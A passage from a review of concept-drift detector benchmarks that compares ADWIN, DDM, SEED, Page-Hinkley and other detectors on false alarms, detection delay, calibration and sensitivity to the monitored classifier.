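GMA, another moving-average detector, had a recall of 100% and a precision of 7% to 8% on every type of gradual drift. That precision is too low for an operator to use the detector, yet GMA had the third-best average rank on gradual drifts.

### A benchmark at default settings

Iovine and colleagues ran ten detectors on 16 streams. The detectors monitored the errors of a simple classifier, which was run with nine different settings. The researchers kept the detectors at their defaults, partly to avoid overfitting and partly because they consider using defaults realistic. They did not test STEPD or ABCD, so SEED is the only one of the three leaders that was tested in both benchmarks.

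No detector was best on every measure.

| | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drifts detected | ADWIN | EWMA, OPTWIN |
| Few false alarms | Page-Hinkley, DDM | SEED, RDDM, ADWIN |
| Short delay | ADWIN, CUSUM, HDDM, SEED | Page-Hinkley, DDM |
| Stable M₁ across classifier settings | SEED | DDM |

EWMA and OPTWIN, a detector with an adaptive window, made too few detections for some of the analyses. The fast detectors did well on the composite score M₁, but Page-Hinkley and DDM were also competitive because they raised few false alarms. In the other benchmark, Page-Hinkley was close to last.

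A Friedman test, which checks whether detectors' ranks differ more than expected by chance, was significant for every measure. Iovine and colleagues then used the Nemenyi test to find which pairs differed. With ten detectors and 16 streams, the test's standard formula requires two average ranks to be at least 3.164 × √(10 × 11/(6 × 16)) ≈ 3.4 places apart for the difference to be significant. The test assumes the streams are independent, but these 16 come from only five sources (the INSECTS data and four generators), so the real uncertainty is larger.

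The same formula gives a rough check on the first ranking. With 14 detectors and seven datasets, two average ranks have to differ by at least about 7.5 places for the difference to be significant. On abrupt label swaps, SEED's average rank was 1.1 and ADWIN's was 7.1, which would not be a significant difference. The gaps between SEED, STEPD and ABCD are much smaller.

### Are gradual drifts harder to find?

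Detectors did worse on gradual drifts in both benchmarks. In Iovine and colleagues' results, most of the hardest streams had gradual drift and most of the easiest had abrupt drift. On real data, Cerqueira and colleagues found that most detectors had lower median F1 scores when the drift was gradual.

In their tests on three synthetic generators, however, F1 was higher on gradual drifts than on abrupt ones in 32 of 36 combinations of detector and generator, tied at zero in three, and lower in one. On the SEA generator, for example, ADWIN's F1 was 0.04 for abrupt drifts and 0.54 for gradual ones.

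The different detection windows probably explain much of this. Cerqueira and colleagues allow more time for gradual drifts, while under Iovine and colleagues' rule a slow drift may have barely developed by the deadline. Slow changes are probably harder to detect early, but the deadline affects the size of the difference and sometimes its direction.

### Quality or sensitivity?

Default settings make it hard to tell whether a detector is good or merely sensitive. Suppose two software libraries include the same CUSUM, but one's default threshold gives an ARL0 of 1,000 and the other's gives 10,000. If the mean rises by half a standard deviation, the average delays are about 31 and 49 observations, as calculated earlier. In a benchmark at default settings, the same method would look fast but prone to false alarms in one library and slow but precise in the other.

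Iovine and colleagues found that Page-Hinkley and DDM detected drift slowly but raised few false alarms, while ADWIN and SEED detected it quickly but raised many. This may partly reflect real differences between the methods and partly the thresholds their designers set. Iovine and colleagues acknowledge that the default settings probably penalised some detectors.

Tuning each detector for its best F1 still leaves the detectors with different false-alarm rates. A bank that accepts two false alarms a year needs to know which detector finds drift fastest at that rate.

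### The model whose errors are monitored

An error-based detector receives only a stream of right and wrong predictions, so changing the model changes the detector's input. Iovine and colleagues ran three detectors with each of three models on one synthetic stream of gradual drifts. The adaptive tree in the last column is a Hoeffding tree that also replaces branches that start to perform badly. The figures are mean time ratios, and higher is better.

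| | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree | Adaptive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 10.4 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| CUSUM | 14.2 | 40.4 | 22.9 |
| DDM | 29.6 | 1.1 | 14.4 |

DDM had the highest ratio with naive Bayes and the lowest with the Hoeffding tree. The drop came entirely from false alarms, which were about 238,000 records apart with naive Bayes and 1,400 apart with the tree. DDM found more of the drifts with the tree (60% instead of 30%) and found them sooner (after 711 records instead of 2,689). The false alarms may be more frequent with the tree because its error rate moves up and down as it adds branches, even when the data have not changed, and DDM compares the error rate with its lowest value so far.

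This is a single stream, and the mean time ratio is an erratic measure. Cerqueira and colleagues made a similar check with five classifiers, using label swaps in the Electricity data, and concluded that the ranking was largely the same for all five. SEED and STEPD were among the top four every time, but some other detectors' rankings varied more, as these F1 scores show.

| | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree | OzaBoost |
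|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| ABCD | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

ABCD ranked first of 12 detectors when the classifier was naive Bayes, but eighth when it was OzaBoost, an ensemble whose later members concentrate on records that earlier ones got wrong. With OzaBoost, Page-Hinkley tied for second, although it is supposedly ineffective at any setting.

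The model matters even more when the evaluator scores a detector by the accuracy of the retrained model. Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 methods this way at default settings, using the classifier's AUROC. On streams with abrupt drift, all six window-based detectors averaged 0.55 with naive Bayes, so the test could not rank them. On one of those streams, a Hoeffding tree retrained at ADWIN's alarms had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. An adaptive random forest, an ensemble of such trees that uses ADWIN to decide when to replace a tree, reached 0.97.

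The two results differ because the models responded differently to the alarms and had different numbers of trees, so comparing them reveals little about ADWIN. Gower-Winter and colleagues similarly found, on 11 real or partly real streams, that the type of classifier often mattered more than whether it used a drift detector.

### Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

In the preprint *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tried to separate a detector's quality from its sensitivity. He generated four kinds of stream, each with 20,000 records, using ten random seeds per kind. In two kinds, based on the SEA and STAGGER generators, the labelling rule changed halfway. In the third, only the inputs changed halfway, and the fourth had no change. The error-based detectors monitored a logistic regression model that kept learning.

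At default settings, the detectors differed widely.

| | False-alarm rate | Missed drifts | Delay when detected, in records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.18 | 60% on SEA | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 0.65 | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.13 | 5% | 90–690 |
| Oda's monitor | 0.00 | none | 500–1,650 |

EDDM, a variant of DDM that tracks the distance between errors, had a false-alarm rate of 1.00.

Oda then tried to adjust each detector so that it raised no false alarms on separate streams without drift, and tested it on new streams. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms at every setting he tried. Page-Hinkley stopped raising them only at a threshold so high that it missed every SEA drift, although it had missed few drifts at its default threshold. After adjustment, ADWIN missed 60% of the SEA drifts. Page-Hinkley's good default result therefore depended on a sensitivity that also produced false alarms,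 which a table of default results cannot show.

Even if a detector raises no false alarms in ten streams, the true share of streams with a false alarm could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Two detectors that both meet the target of no observed false alarms could therefore have quite different false-alarm rates. Oda re-implemented WATCH, an anytime-valid method that monitors a deployed model, and chose a setting that raised no false alarms on the calibration streams, but it then raised false alarms on two of five new streams.

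The error-based detectors that Oda could calibrate still raised alarms when only the inputs changed. He counts these alarms as mistakes because the labelling rule stayed the same and retraining barely helped, raising accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896 with 2,000 labels. But if the new inputs are harder cases, an operator might want to know about them even if retraining would not help, so the alarms are clearly wrong only if every alarm leads to retraining.

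His own monitor is meant to tell the two situations apart. It trains one classifier to guess whether a record is old or new from the inputs alone, and another to guess from the inputs and the label. If the label improves the guess, the relationship between inputs and labels has changed. In 40 runs, the monitor had no false alarms or misses and always named the right type of change. But it needs prompt labels, and when they came 1,000 records late, it detected changes in the labelling rule 1,000 records later.

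The result is promising but narrow, and the method of comparison is more convincing than the ranking. The designer of the winning detector also designed the test, which used four simple kinds of synthetic stream with at most one abrupt change each. On the STAGGER streams, WATCH found the change within 34 to 51 records, while Oda's monitor needed at least 500 records to detect any change.

### An older comparison with opposite results

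In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) compared detectors that monitor errors with detectors that monitor inputs. They trained a model, kept it fixed, and tested it on batches of new data. On abrupt synthetic drifts, ADWIN detected every drift in the first affected batch, with no false alarms, for all five classifiers tested. DDM and EDDM missed every drift.

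These results are almost the reverse of Oda's, where DDM found nearly every drift but raised many false alarms, and ADWIN missed most of the SEA drifts. One difference is that the model in the 2022 study never learned from new data, so its error rate stayed high after the drift. In Oda's study, the model adapted, so a slow detector could miss the period when errors were high. The size of the changes and the detectors' settings may also have differed.

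On the Electricity data, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues treated a known market change on 2 May 1997 as the drift. DDM had a false-positive rate of 0 with three classifiers and 1 with the other two, another sign of how much the classifier matters. But the test period began only about two weeks before the change, and each batch covered one week, so a rate of 1 means false alarms in about two batches. On a dataset of airline delays, ADWIN with naive Bayes did best, with a false alarm on one of the two days before the drift.

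Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues concluded that the detectors were "not fully reliable" as alarm systems. One reason was that error-based detectors raised more false alarms when drifts were very gradual, with false-positive rates of up to 1 for drifts that took 10,000 records or more. This is strange, because data from before a drift cannot depend on how long the drift will take. They generated these streams with MOA, where the user sets the centre of a drift, not its start. If they took the centre as the start, a drift 20,000 records wide would have begun 10,000 records earlier than they thought, and many of the "false" alarms may have been correct.

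### Which findings recur

SEED's results are the most consistent. It led the benchmark of tuned detectors, though tuning didn't improve its results, and it stayed in the top four with all five classifiers. In Iovine and colleagues' tests, it was fast and stable but raised more false alarms than some other detectors. STEPD was nearly as good in the first benchmark, but neither Iovine and colleagues nor Oda tested it. EWMA did badly in both large benchmarks, and its F1 was zero with all five classifiers.

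Detectors that monitor only the inputs repeatedly missed changes in the labelling rule. ABCD(X) scored zero on label swaps, and D3, which trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, missed every SEA and STAGGER change in Oda's study. This finding is safe to generalise because an input monitor has no access to the labels.

The rankings of ADWIN, DDM and Page-Hinkley depend on the test protocol. On abrupt SEA drifts, ADWIN had perfect results in the 2022 study, a 60% miss rate in Oda's and an F1 of 0.04 in Cerqueira and colleagues'. The three studies differed in the classifier, the settings, the size of the change and the scoring rule. In the 2022 study, changing only the classifier made no difference to ADWIN's result on SEA. But no study varied all four factors separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.
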